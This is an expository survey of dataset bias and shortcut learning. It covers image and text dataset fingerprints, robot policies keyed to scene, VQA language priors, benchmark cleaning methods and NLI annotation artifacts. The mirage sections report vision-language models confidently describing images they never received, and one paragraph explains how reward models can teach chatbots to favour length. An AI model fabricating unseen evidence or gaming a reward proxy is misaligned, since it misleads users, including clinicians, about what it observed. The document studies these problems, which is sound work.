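The datasets of 2011 were small and had different purposes, but a neural network can also tell large, varied datasets apart. In a 2025 ICLR paper, Liu and He tested three of the largest and most general collections they could find: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with about a billion images from the web archive Common Crawl. They trained a network on a million images from each, and it identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

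The result held for other choices of datasets. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of picking three datasets from a list of six, and accuracy exceeded 62% in every case and 80% in 16 of them. The result did not require a powerful model either, since a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

Memorisation could not explain the score. As a control, Liu and He randomly divided images from YFCC alone into three pseudo-datasets, so the sets had no systematic differences. A network could memorise which set each training image belonged to when there were up to 10,000 per set, but not when there were 100,000, and it did no better than guessing on new images. With the real datasets, training on more images made the network more accurate on new images.

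Twenty machine-learning researchers tried the task too. They could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked. Their accuracy still averaged only 45.4%, and only two got above 50%. The 14 with experience in computer vision did no better than the rest. Some of the clues they reported were useful, such as the white backgrounds in DataComp, but others, such as the presence of people, fit all three collections.

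These collections have no labels in common, so Liu and He could not repeat the car experiment. They trained networks to recognise when different crops came from the same picture, and compared the networks' losses, where lower is better. A network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76 on new YFCC images and 2.67 on DataComp. On each of the six datasets, the network trained on that dataset did best. A network trained on an equal mixture of the six, with no more images in total, had the lowest average loss.

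### What the classifier uses

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, looked for the clues by removing information from the images and training a new classifier on what was left. Each row below is a partial-input test on the same three collections.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images (shorter training) | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2% |
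| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point | 73.1% |
| A map of object types, such as sky or wall | 69.8% |
| A one-sentence caption written by a model | 63.8% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| One average colour | 48.5% |

Almost every kind of information was enough to beat guessing by a wide margin. Even the average colour helped, because YFCC pictures are darker than the others. The rows do not measure separate shares of the bias, because the clues overlap. An outline, for example, often reveals what the object is. Zeng and colleagues concluded that the collections differ substantially in content, with many outdoor scenes in YFCC and many digital graphics in DataComp.

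Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, think that the classifiers mostly detect traces of the images' original sizes. The collections store images at different sizes, and resizing them to the 224 × 224 pixels that a network takes as input leaves faint traces of the original size. Liu and He had blurred the images and added noise to destroy this kind of trace, and accuracy had stayed high, but Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that traces of resizing survive this treatment.

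In their most convincing experiment, they gave trained classifiers computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the three networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. When the textures were 640 × 640, a common size in CC, the networks most often assigned them to CC.

They also shrank each image, enlarged it again and subtracted the original, and networks trained on the differences alone reached 88 to 89%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because shrinking an image removes fine detail, including the edges of objects, so the differences still contain some of the picture. Shrinking every image to 112 × 112 before enlarging it to 224 × 224 lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%, which suggests that size matters a good deal, though most of the advantage over guessing remained.

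To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou grouped images without training on dataset names. They described each image with DINOv2, an existing network trained without labels to give similar descriptions to different crops of the same picture. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the descriptions into three clusters, and matched clusters to datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy. This assigned only 47% of images to the correct dataset, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The same procedure recovered the ten object types in a standard test set with 82% accuracy.

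That figure probably understates the differences in content. A clustering algorithm groups pictures by whatever varies most, perhaps animals versus buildings, and can miss a moderate difference between sources that cuts across those groups. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, a classifier given only captions still named the source of 64% of them. A little of the technical trace could survive in the captions, since a small, blurry image might get a vaguer one. Among the correctly clustered pictures, those from CC mostly showed people, clothes and interiors, those from DataComp resembled product photographs, and those from YFCC showed landscapes and streets. The datasets therefore differ in content, though by less than 84.7% suggests, and nobody has measured how much less.

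### Text collections

Classifiers can also tell apart the text datasets that developers use to train large language models. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) examined seven datasets, all filtered from Common Crawl. A classifier distinguished C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb with 74.8% accuracy, although their makers had used similar filters. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached 88%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

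Mansour and Heckel then tried to remove the differences between the datasets. Removing line breaks, bullet points and other formatting lowered the accuracy of telling C4 from FineWeb from 87% to 72%. Having a language model rewrite every text lowered it to 83% when the instructions were to keep the structure, and to 66% when they discouraged formatting. A classifier using only word counts reached 63%. Formatting, vocabulary and subject matter all contributed, but none explained the whole result.

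Language models also picked up the distinguishing features of the collections they were trained on. When models were trained on three of the collections, a classifier trained only on the original collections traced the models' text to the right collection 89% of the time. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same approach to the models themselves, trying to identify which of them wrote a given text.

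Mansour and Heckel called the differences "bias" in an earlier version of their paper. They changed the word to "fingerprints" because "bias" might make readers think of prejudice about race or gender. "Fingerprints" is also more neutral about whether the differences are harmful.

### Whether a recognisable dataset is a harmful one

One objection to this work is that a trace can identify a dataset without affecting anything users care about. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with software that sharpens detail, then trained a classifier that separated the copies from the originals with 95% accuracy, although both showed the same things. The accuracy would have been just as high if the two sets had shown entirely different subjects.

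Mansour and Heckel's results allow a rough test of the objection, because they also measured perplexity, which is lower when a language model predicts a text better. In the group of three collections that the classifier separated most easily (94% accuracy), models tested on a collection they were not trained on had on average 46% higher perplexity than the model trained on that collection. In the group that was hardest to separate (68%), the difference was 11%. Collections that are easier to tell apart therefore tend to show worse transfer, though the groups in between do not follow this order exactly.

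Part of that penalty may come from formatting. In DCLM, one of the seven collections, a blank line very often follows a sentence, and a model that has never seen this habit has a higher loss at each one. DCLM was among the easiest collections to recognise, yet a model trained on it had the lowest perplexity of any single-collection model on Paloma, a broad outside test. A model trained on a mixture of all seven did slightly better, with a perplexity of 41.2 against 42.2. How easily a collection can be recognised is therefore a poor measure of harm, though it is a reason to check for it.

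The harm is easiest to see when training combines several datasets and an example's source dataset predicts its label. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained text classifiers on 18 datasets, most of which contained examples of only one label. The AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when each dataset in turn was held out entirely. Like any cross-dataset test, this one cannot detect a shortcut that the held-out dataset shares with the rest, a problem already known from medical imaging.

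Such a test can also give opposite impressions depending on which dataset is used for training. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) studied two collections of Urdu news. In the first, fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. A language model trained on it labelled 99.7% of the articles in the second as fake, although only half were. Both kinds of article in the second collection averaged 160 words or more, so a model that had learned to label long articles as fake would label nearly all of them fake. Training on the second collection, where length did not distinguish fake articles from real ones, and testing on the first gave a fairly good F1 score of 0.77 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). A researcher who ran only this second test would not have discovered the problem with length.

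In robotics, the effect is visible in what the robot does. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three programs trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded robot actions from many laboratories. Each laboratory had its own cameras, rooms and tasks. In a simulation, the researchers instructed the programs to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently picked up a can of Coke instead, a task that occurs only in another sub-dataset. The programs apparently chose the task by which sub-dataset the scene resembled, not by the instruction.

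Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strong such a link can be. Let $u$ be what matters for the task, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ something that should not matter, such as the camera position. Suppose that two equally large sub-datasets share no values of either, and that $u$ and $v$ are unrelated within each. The normalised mutual information, which is 0 when $u$ and $v$ are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other, is then

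$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the variety of $u$ and of $v$ inside the two sub-datasets, in bits. With one task and one camera position in each, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With eight equally common tasks and eight equally common positions in each, $C$ is 12 and the link falls to 0.25. It never quite reaches zero, because the camera position still reveals the sub-dataset. Only overlap between the sub-datasets can remove that clue.

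Xing and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm. The training demonstrations showed one object from one camera position and a different object from another. When the researchers swapped the pairings after training, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts and often carried out the task it had been shown from that camera position. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The robot stopped doing the wrong task, and success rose to 75%. Generating artificial views of the existing scenes from the other camera position also raised success, to 55%, so the improvement with the third object may not have come from extra practice alone.

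Variety alone was not enough. In a simulated version, the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, and success on the swapped pairings fell to zero.

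## 2015 onward: questions about images answered without the image

The robot programs that Xing and colleagues tested relied on the scene and ignored the instruction. Programs for visual question answering, the task of answering questions about pictures, tend to rely on the question and ignore the picture, because they can often guess the answer from the wording. The team that built the first large dataset for this task measured the problem in the paper introducing the dataset.

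Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, started with 204,721 photographs of everyday scenes and paid online workers to write three questions about each. The instructions asked for questions that would stump a "smart robot" but that any person could answer by looking at the picture. Ten other people then answered each question. If $n$ of them gave the same answer as a program, the program scored

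$$\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\, 1\right),$$

so any answer that three people had given earned full marks.

| What the answerer received | Best program | People |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 50.4% | 40.8% |
| Question and picture | 57.8% | 83.3% |

Seeing the picture more than doubled people's accuracy but raised the program's by only about seven points. Without the picture, the program was more accurate than people, presumably because it had learned from the training questions which answers were common. Of the yes/no answers, 58.8% were "yes", and 26% of the numerical answers were "2". *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that "tennis" was the correct answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is".

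Some of the skew came from the way the workers wrote the questions. Someone looking at a photograph is more likely to ask "Is there a clock?" if the photograph shows one. On questions that began "Is there", the program scored 86.5% without the picture and 86.4% with it. On "How many" questions, its score fell from 43.8% to 40.3% when it was given the picture.

### Two pictures for each question

One remedy is to pair each question with two pictures that need different answers. *Yin and Yang* (2015) did this for yes/no questions about clipart scenes by asking workers to rearrange each scene until the answer flipped. *Graph-Structured Representations for Visual Question Answering* (2016) gave credit only when a program answered correctly for both scenes in a pair. A program without access to the scenes gives the same answer for both, so it always scores zero.

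Because workers cannot rearrange a photograph, *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) had them look through photographs similar to the original for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. The search could fail, for instance when the question was about a woman and none of the similar photographs contained one. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, was published at a conference in 2017. About 195,000 of its 443,000 training question-picture pairs came from this search, so roughly a fifth of the original training questions seem to have no second photograph.

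The pairing helped less than one might expect. A question-only program scored 48.2% on the original dataset and 43.0% on VQA v2. It still scored 68% on yes/no questions, although complete pairing and strict scoring would have held it to 50%. Two likely reasons are the incomplete pairing and the scoring rule, which can give full marks to both "yes" and "no" when people disagree about a picture.

Those scores come from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, by Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017). They pointed out that VQA v2 still had a similar mix of answers in training and testing, so learning the common answers still helped. They kept the images and questions but changed the split, and called the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors". They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, such as all the "What color is the" questions with the answer "white", and put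 each whole group in either training or testing. They also tried to make sure that the words needed in the test appeared somewhere in training. In the version made from the original dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test.

| Program | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 32.1% | 8.8% |
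| Question only | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Question and picture, simple program | 51.6% | 19.7% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Winner of the 2016 VQA contest | 59.7% | 36.3% |

Every program lost more than 20 points, and two swapped ranks. But the contest winner's lead over the question-only program grew from 16.7 to 20.4 points, so the winner was using some information from the pictures under both conditions.

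A lower score on VQA-CP does not prove that a program ignores the picture. It is sensible to guess that a blurry plate is white because most plates are, but VQA-CP penalizes that guess. A developer who knows how the split was made can also raise a program's score without using the picture, by having the program avoid the common training answers.

### Filters made with language models

Later programs attached image processing to a large language model, which already had a great deal of general knowledge. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, describe two benchmarks meant to require more than that knowledge. MMStar's makers removed candidate questions that language models could answer without the image, then chose the final set by hand. The makers of MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the MMMU collection of college-level questions in many subjects,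 began by removing the questions that text-only models got right.

A filter of this kind removes only the questions that models of its day could answer. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 four-option questions in MMMU-Pro (48%) without seeing any image, according to *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). This Stanford study brought the problem back to wide attention that March.

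### Mirages

Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes an image that nobody supplied and expresses no doubt. They wrote 200 questions about images, such as what kind of fracture an X-ray shows, and sent them to leading models with no image attached. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. Adding a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. Asked which celestial object the image showed, one model described Mars, another Saturn and a third the Moon. *Detect Before You Leap* (June 2026) found mirage rates between 57.3% and 75.0% across 14 models.

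Ordinary training does little to prevent this. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image. The difference between their average training losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

the information that the image $V$ carries about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. When questions mostly give away their answers, this quantity is small, and training has little reason to favour the model that looks. The usual training data also contain no missing images, so the loss does not depend at all on what a model does when one is missing.

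A mirage becomes a problem for the benchmark, and not only for the model, when it leads to a right answer. Asadi and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Google's Gemini on six benchmarks, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks at the upper end.

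These percentages include what the models would have got right by guessing. A model that scores 76% on four-option questions with the images and guesses at random without them still "keeps" a third of its accuracy. GPT-5.1 kept 63% of its accuracy on MMMU-Pro (48% out of 76%), but only 45% of its accuracy above chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions, half of which can be answered correctly by random guessing.

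The paper also states that in every case the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added. Its counts from another experiment don't quite match this. In that experiment, Gemini-3-Pro correctly answered 32% of the questions in MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, without images and 69% with them, so the images added 37 points, more than the model scored without them. The two experiments may have used different settings.

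The prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer, so it had no permitted way to object that the image was missing. They also named the benchmark, and Asadi and colleagues found separately that naming it raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images. These scores are therefore better evidence about the questions than about how a model would behave if a doctor forgot to attach a scan.

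ReXVQA is a collection of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a language model on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. The model could not process images and had 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On the private test questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models and the radiologists' average, the latter by more than 10%. The underlying model had come out nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

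The comparison was uneven because the small model had been trained on the benchmark's own training questions. It had learned patterns linking ReXVQA's questions to their answers, which are no use in a hospital. But a benchmark that ranks such a model above radiologists does not measure the ability to read an X-ray, whichever model is tested.

Asadi and colleagues also compared leaving the image out without comment with telling GPT-5.1 that it was missing and asking for a best guess. Accuracy was lower when the model was told to guess on all three benchmarks they tried, and on MMMU-Pro it was lower in 23 of 30 subjects. They suggest that a model answering as if it had an image uses patterns that it does not use when told to guess. This is a result for one model, and the added sentence may just have made it more cautious or changed how long it reasoned. Either way, designers who look for weak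 questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

### How much of the filtering is luck

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for cleaning an existing benchmark. It tests all the models being compared without images and deletes every question that at least one of them answers correctly. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images. An optional step trains a text-only model to find more questions to delete. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, B-Clean removed between 74% and 77% of the questions in each of three benchmarks.

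Much of that would have happened anyway. Three people picking at random among five options will, between them, get a given question right at least once with probability

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^3 = 0.488.$$

So they would have deleted 49% of a benchmark with five options per question, and 58% of one with four. The published counts also allow a check on whether the models' successes without images were independent of one another. If they had been, the share of questions removed could be calculated from each model's success rate.

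| Benchmark | Options | Three random guessers | Same success rates, independent | Actually removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 5 | 49% | 79% | 77% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 5 | 49% | 82% | 74% |
| MMMU-Pro | 4 | 58% | 85% | 75% |

The models did better than random guessers, so the text does help. But on MicroVQA the last two columns are almost equal. If a fixed set of questions could be answered from the text alone, the models would mostly have gotten the same ones right, and the last column would be well below the one before it. So most of the questions deleted from MicroVQA were probably ones that some model got right by luck, or through knowledge or a habit that the others lacked.

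The remaining questions are also a biased sample. A question stays only if all three models chose a wrong answer from the text, which favours questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, down from 61.5% on the full set and below the 20% expected from random guessing. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much of the original score came from the text.

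To correct for misleading text, Roh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BUZZY*, run a model with and without the image and subtract half of each option's text-only score from its score with the image. This raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, on MMStar from 41.0% to 43.7%. Some gain was to be expected, because MMStar excludes questions that language models answered from the text, so the option with the highest text-only score is wrong there more often than usual. But the method also had the highest average accuracy across five benchmarks for each of the five models tested, so MMStar's filtering doesn't fully explain the improvement.

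Asadi and colleagues report that B-Clean changed the order of the models on two of the three benchmarks, but both changes are within the noise. On MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 by 68.2% to 67.1%, a difference of about five questions out of 428. On MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark, the gap between the same two models went from 0.4 points before cleaning to 2 points in the other direction afterward, or about ten questions. Asadi and colleagues say the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

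Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Five models answered 4,751 questions from ten collections without images. At least one model was right on 61% of the multiple-choice questions, whereas five random guessers would have reached 70%. This doesn't show that the text was useless, because GPT-5.5 returned nothing for 79% of the questions, and on MMMU-Pro the models averaged only 10% even *with* the images, perhaps because a limit on answer length cut them short. Excluding MMMU-Pro, the figures are about 69% for the models and 67% for the guessers, which is still very weak evidence either way.

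Their open-ended questions are more informative, because a random guess is almost never right. At least one model answered 17.5% of these correctly without the image. The figure was 8% for a collection of scanned documents and 33% for a collection of infographics, presumably because infographics often present publicly known facts.

Repeating the test is a simple way to separate luck from knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of 522 visual reasoning tasks from October, gave a model three attempts at each task without the image. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Nearly all of the 67 were sound, and deleting every task passed even once would have removed them. One question was what process had made the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, where the words "muddy" and "rescue" are enough to suggest a flood.

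### Training on the test set

Running a model without images shows what it can answer now, but not what a model could learn to answer after seeing more questions of the same kind, which is how the small language model beat the radiologists. Many recent benchmarks have no training questions to experiment with, so Brown and colleagues (November 2025, revised October 2026) recommend that designers experiment with the test questions before releasing them.

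The Test-set Stress-Test splits the test questions at random into five parts. A text-only model with 7 billion parameters trains on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts, then answers the fifth. Five rounds cover every question, and in each round the model answers only questions left out of that round's training. The score for a multiple-choice question is the probability the model gives the correct option, and the score for a numerical question depends on how close the answer is. The researchers then subtract the same model's score before training. The procedure takes 36 minutes on one processor for a benchmark of 5,130 questions.

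| Benchmark | Text-only model before training | After training on the other parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

In the two benchmarks with large gains, a program generated the questions from templates. VSI-Bench's questions are about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in videos of rooms, and the answer to over half of its counting questions is "2". Some CV-Bench questions are about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that mentioned them, and a bookcase was the closer object in none of the 42 that mentioned one.

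On MMMU, the model learned almost nothing from the other questions. Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that it relied mostly on knowledge it had before any exposure to the benchmark. For example, a model can estimate the height of a refrigerator because refrigerators are much the same everywhere. By contrast, a model can learn the pattern of the answer "2" in VSI-Bench only from the benchmark or from data made in the same way. Larger language models did better without images on MMMU but not on VSI-Bench, which fits this account.

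A designer can remove a pattern by varying the answers, but prior knowledge is harder to deal with because every new language model may have more of it. Patterns can inflate scores even when the test questions stay secret. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about rooms not in the test, then trained a video model on them. The model's score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them.

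The two categories overlap. VSI-Bench includes questions about the length of household objects, and its dishwashers are 90 cm long on average, with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm. A model could already know this typical length or learn it from the other questions. The zero gain for MMMU also depends on how answers are scored. When Brown and colleagues counted correct answers instead of averaging probabilities, the gain was 5.4 points, about the same as on MMStar.

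Even so, the method detects something that an ordinary test without images misses. Before training, the text-only model scored 24.2 on MMStar and 25.5 on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, both close to chance. Training raised its score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench.

### Pruning and the comparison with random removal

Each question's score also shows how easily a model can answer it from the text. Iterative Bias Pruning deletes the highest-scoring questions in batches and retrains the text-only model after each batch, because deleting questions changes which answers are common among the rest. It stops when it has deleted a set number of questions or no high scores remain. The loop follows an earlier method called AFLite.

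Brown and colleagues compared each pruned benchmark with one from which they had deleted the same number of questions at random, a check the B-Clean experiments did not include. They measured the gap between scores with and without the video for the model they had trained on the 10,000 extra questions.

| Version of VSI-Bench | Questions removed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 12.4 |
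| Random removal | 54% | 12.4 |
| Automatic pruning within each question type | 54% | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Filters written by hand | 54% | 16.7 |

The hand-written filters used simple statistics, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. They lowered the model's score without video from 44.7 to 32.0 and its score with video from 57.1 to 48.7, which widened the gap between the two from 12.4 to 16.7. An automatic version that did not filter within question types removed 19.5% of the questions and left the gap at 12.4.

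Deleting the 100 MMMU questions with the largest learned gains widened another model's gap from 6.7 to 7.5 points. A thousand random deletions of the same size gave gaps between 4.6 and 8.75, so the pruning had no detectable effect. This is consistent with MMMU having few patterns to remove, but the evidence is weak because this model's gap hardly changed on the filtered VSI-Bench either.

This approach is less circular than B-Clean, since the models being compared are not used to select the questions to delete. But the selection still depends on the diagnostic. Brown and colleagues also built a simpler one that predicts answers from hand-picked features, such as the typical size of an object. Together, the two diagnostics selected 1,132 questions for deletion and agreed on only 68, although they ranked questions by somewhat different scores and had different budgets. The hand-written filters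 removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about direction and 2% of the easy ones. The new benchmark therefore tests a different mixture of skills, which is why Brown and colleagues released it separately.

Designers can sometimes rewrite the answers instead of deleting questions. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collected 384 inconsistencies that reviewers had found in scientific papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text, and asked models to identify each one from four options. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any part of the paper. Editing the wrong options did not reduce this enough. The team then converted all the options into a uniform structured format, with the evidence and the claim in separate fields, and accuracy without the paper dropped to 34.0%, where chance is 25%. Most of the model's original advantage over chance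 had evidently come from the length and phrasing of the options.

### Text habits or imagined pictures

These repairs all act on the text. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, June 2026) argued that this may not be enough, because mirages could have two causes. A model might answer from the wording alone, or it might form an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answer as though it had seen it.

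They looked for signs of this inside two open models while the models were answering questions *with* images. Nobody can observe directly whether such an answer relies on the image, so they used the model's response without the image as a proxy. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model had given the same answer in similar words without the image, and "non-mirage-like" if it had instead said that it needed one. To keep the topic of a question from predicting the label, they had another model paraphrase each question four times and kept cases in which different wordings of one question, with the same image, received different labels.

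A simple linear classifier then predicted the label from the model's internal activity. For the smaller model, it was right 75% of the time on VQA-RAD, the radiology benchmark, and 65% on MMMU-Pro. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 62% and 58% of the time. Another version reached 97% on VQA-RAD, but it used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image. The labels came from comparing the same two conditions, so a high score was almost guaranteed.

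The case for two causes rests on differences between benchmarks. Ben-Levi and colleagues measured how much a question's text raises the log-probability of the correct answer $a^*$, compared with an empty prompt $Q_\emptyset$ such as "What is the answer?":

$$\log p(a^* \mid Q) - \log p(a^* \mid Q_\emptyset).$$

For the smaller model, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro and 0.30 on MedXpertQA, but −0.41 on VQA-RAD, where the text made the right answer less likely. The researchers suspect that the model was imagining pictures there, since mirages were also common on VQA-RAD, but the evidence for this hypothesis is thin. The classifier did no better when they separated questions that needed the image from those that people could answer from the text. The labels are also rough, because a model can use the image carefully and still arrive at the obvious guess.

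The distinction may not matter much to a benchmark's designer. If a model has no image, any image details it generates come from the question and its training, so a correct answer still means that the question did not require the image. The distinction matters more to someone trying to fix the model, because cleaning a benchmark's text will not stop a model from describing scans it never received.

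Ahmed and colleagues trained models to say that an image did not support an answer when it was blank, a wrong image of the same kind, or a wrong image of a different kind. The training also included questions paired with the right image. Before training, ten models answered as if the image were valid in 45% to 88% of cases where it was not. After training, the rates were between 3% and 18%. The models learned to reject blank images most easily and had the most difficulty with wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray.

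The mirage rate depended heavily on the choice of training examples. In a separate experiment with one model, training only on questions with their correct images raised the rate from 45% to 96%. When the training also included refusals to unanswerable text questions, but no blank or wrong images, the rate was still 77%. The full method also led models to refuse some questions with valid images. Across four training runs of the same model, the share refused ranged from 3.5% to 25%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most unnecessary refusals.

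## 2016 onward: language tests answered from surface cues

Programs can also take shortcuts on text-only tests. In the 2016 Story Cloze task, a program reads a four-sentence story and chooses between two endings. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) report that another team got the best results at the time with a simple classifier that ignored the story and judged the endings by their writing style.

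Much of the later evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. There are usually three labels, for a premise that implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral).

### Sentences written to order

The two best-known datasets for this task are SNLI, with about 550,000 sentence pairs, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. SNLI takes its premises from existing photo captions, and MultiNLI takes them from sources such as fiction, letters and telephone speech. Paid online workers wrote three hypotheses for each premise: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely not true. The SNLI instructions gave the example premise "Two dogs are running through a field", with the hypotheses "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and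 "The pets are sitting on a couch" (not true).

Because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind, the labels are almost equally common. In 2018 two teams, Poliak's and Gururangan and Swayamdipta's, independently ran a partial-input test, training classifiers on the hypotheses alone. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and Swayamdipta's team used an off-the-shelf program that took only single words and pairs of adjacent words as input.

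| Dataset and team | Always guessing the most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Gururangan and colleagues | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| SNLI, Poliak and colleagues | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, Poliak and colleagues | 35.5% | 55.5% |

To find the giveaway words, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the pointwise mutual information of each word and label,

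$$\log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})},$$

which is high when a word occurs with a label more often than it would by chance. They first added 100 to every count, which keeps very rare words from dominating the list.

The words show how the workers wrote their hypotheses. For a true hypothesis they made the premise vaguer, turning a dog into an "animal" and a guitar into an "instrument". For a neutral one they added a detail or a motive, with words such as "tall", "sad" and "because". For a false one they used "nobody", "no" or "nothing", or described the person as "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity. In Poliak and colleagues' count, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The example in the instructions may have encouraged some of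 these habits, since it contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and adds a motive to the neutral sentence.

Length was another clue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer followed from the premise.

Length can also be a cue in the data used to train chatbots. People compare two answers and mark the better one, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers during training. If people usually choose the longer answer, whether because it contains more or because it looks more thorough, the reward model can predict most of their choices by scoring longer answers higher. The chatbot will then learn to write long answers. The corresponding partial-input test would give a classifier only the two word counts.

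### Easy and hard examples

Gururangan and colleagues next tested how much the performance of full models, which read both sentences, depended on these artifacts. They divided each test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" examples, which it had mislabelled. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts.

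But 72.7% is far above the one-third that random guessing would get, so the model must also have made considerable use of the premise. Like the questions left after B-Clean, the hard examples tend to have wording that suggests a wrong label, which can lower the score of even a model that uses the premise well.

Deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word only in the other two classes, so it becomes a clue that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

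Hypotheses can give away the label even when crowd workers did not write them. Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat always guessing the most common label on six. In SPR, one of the six, a program had generated the hypotheses from templates. The hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, compared with 65.4% for guessing the most common label and 80.6% for the best published system. It had learned, for example, that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign was sentient" probably false. Poliak and colleagues did not consider this strictly wrong, because it is knowledge about the world, but it makes the premise unnecessary.

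In another dataset, FN+, the cue was bad grammar. Its makers had replaced a word in each premise, sometimes with one that did not fit, as in "That is the way the system creations". In a sample of 50 hypotheses that the model had correctly labelled as implied, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% in a sample of 50 that it had correctly labelled as not implied.

### Matching words

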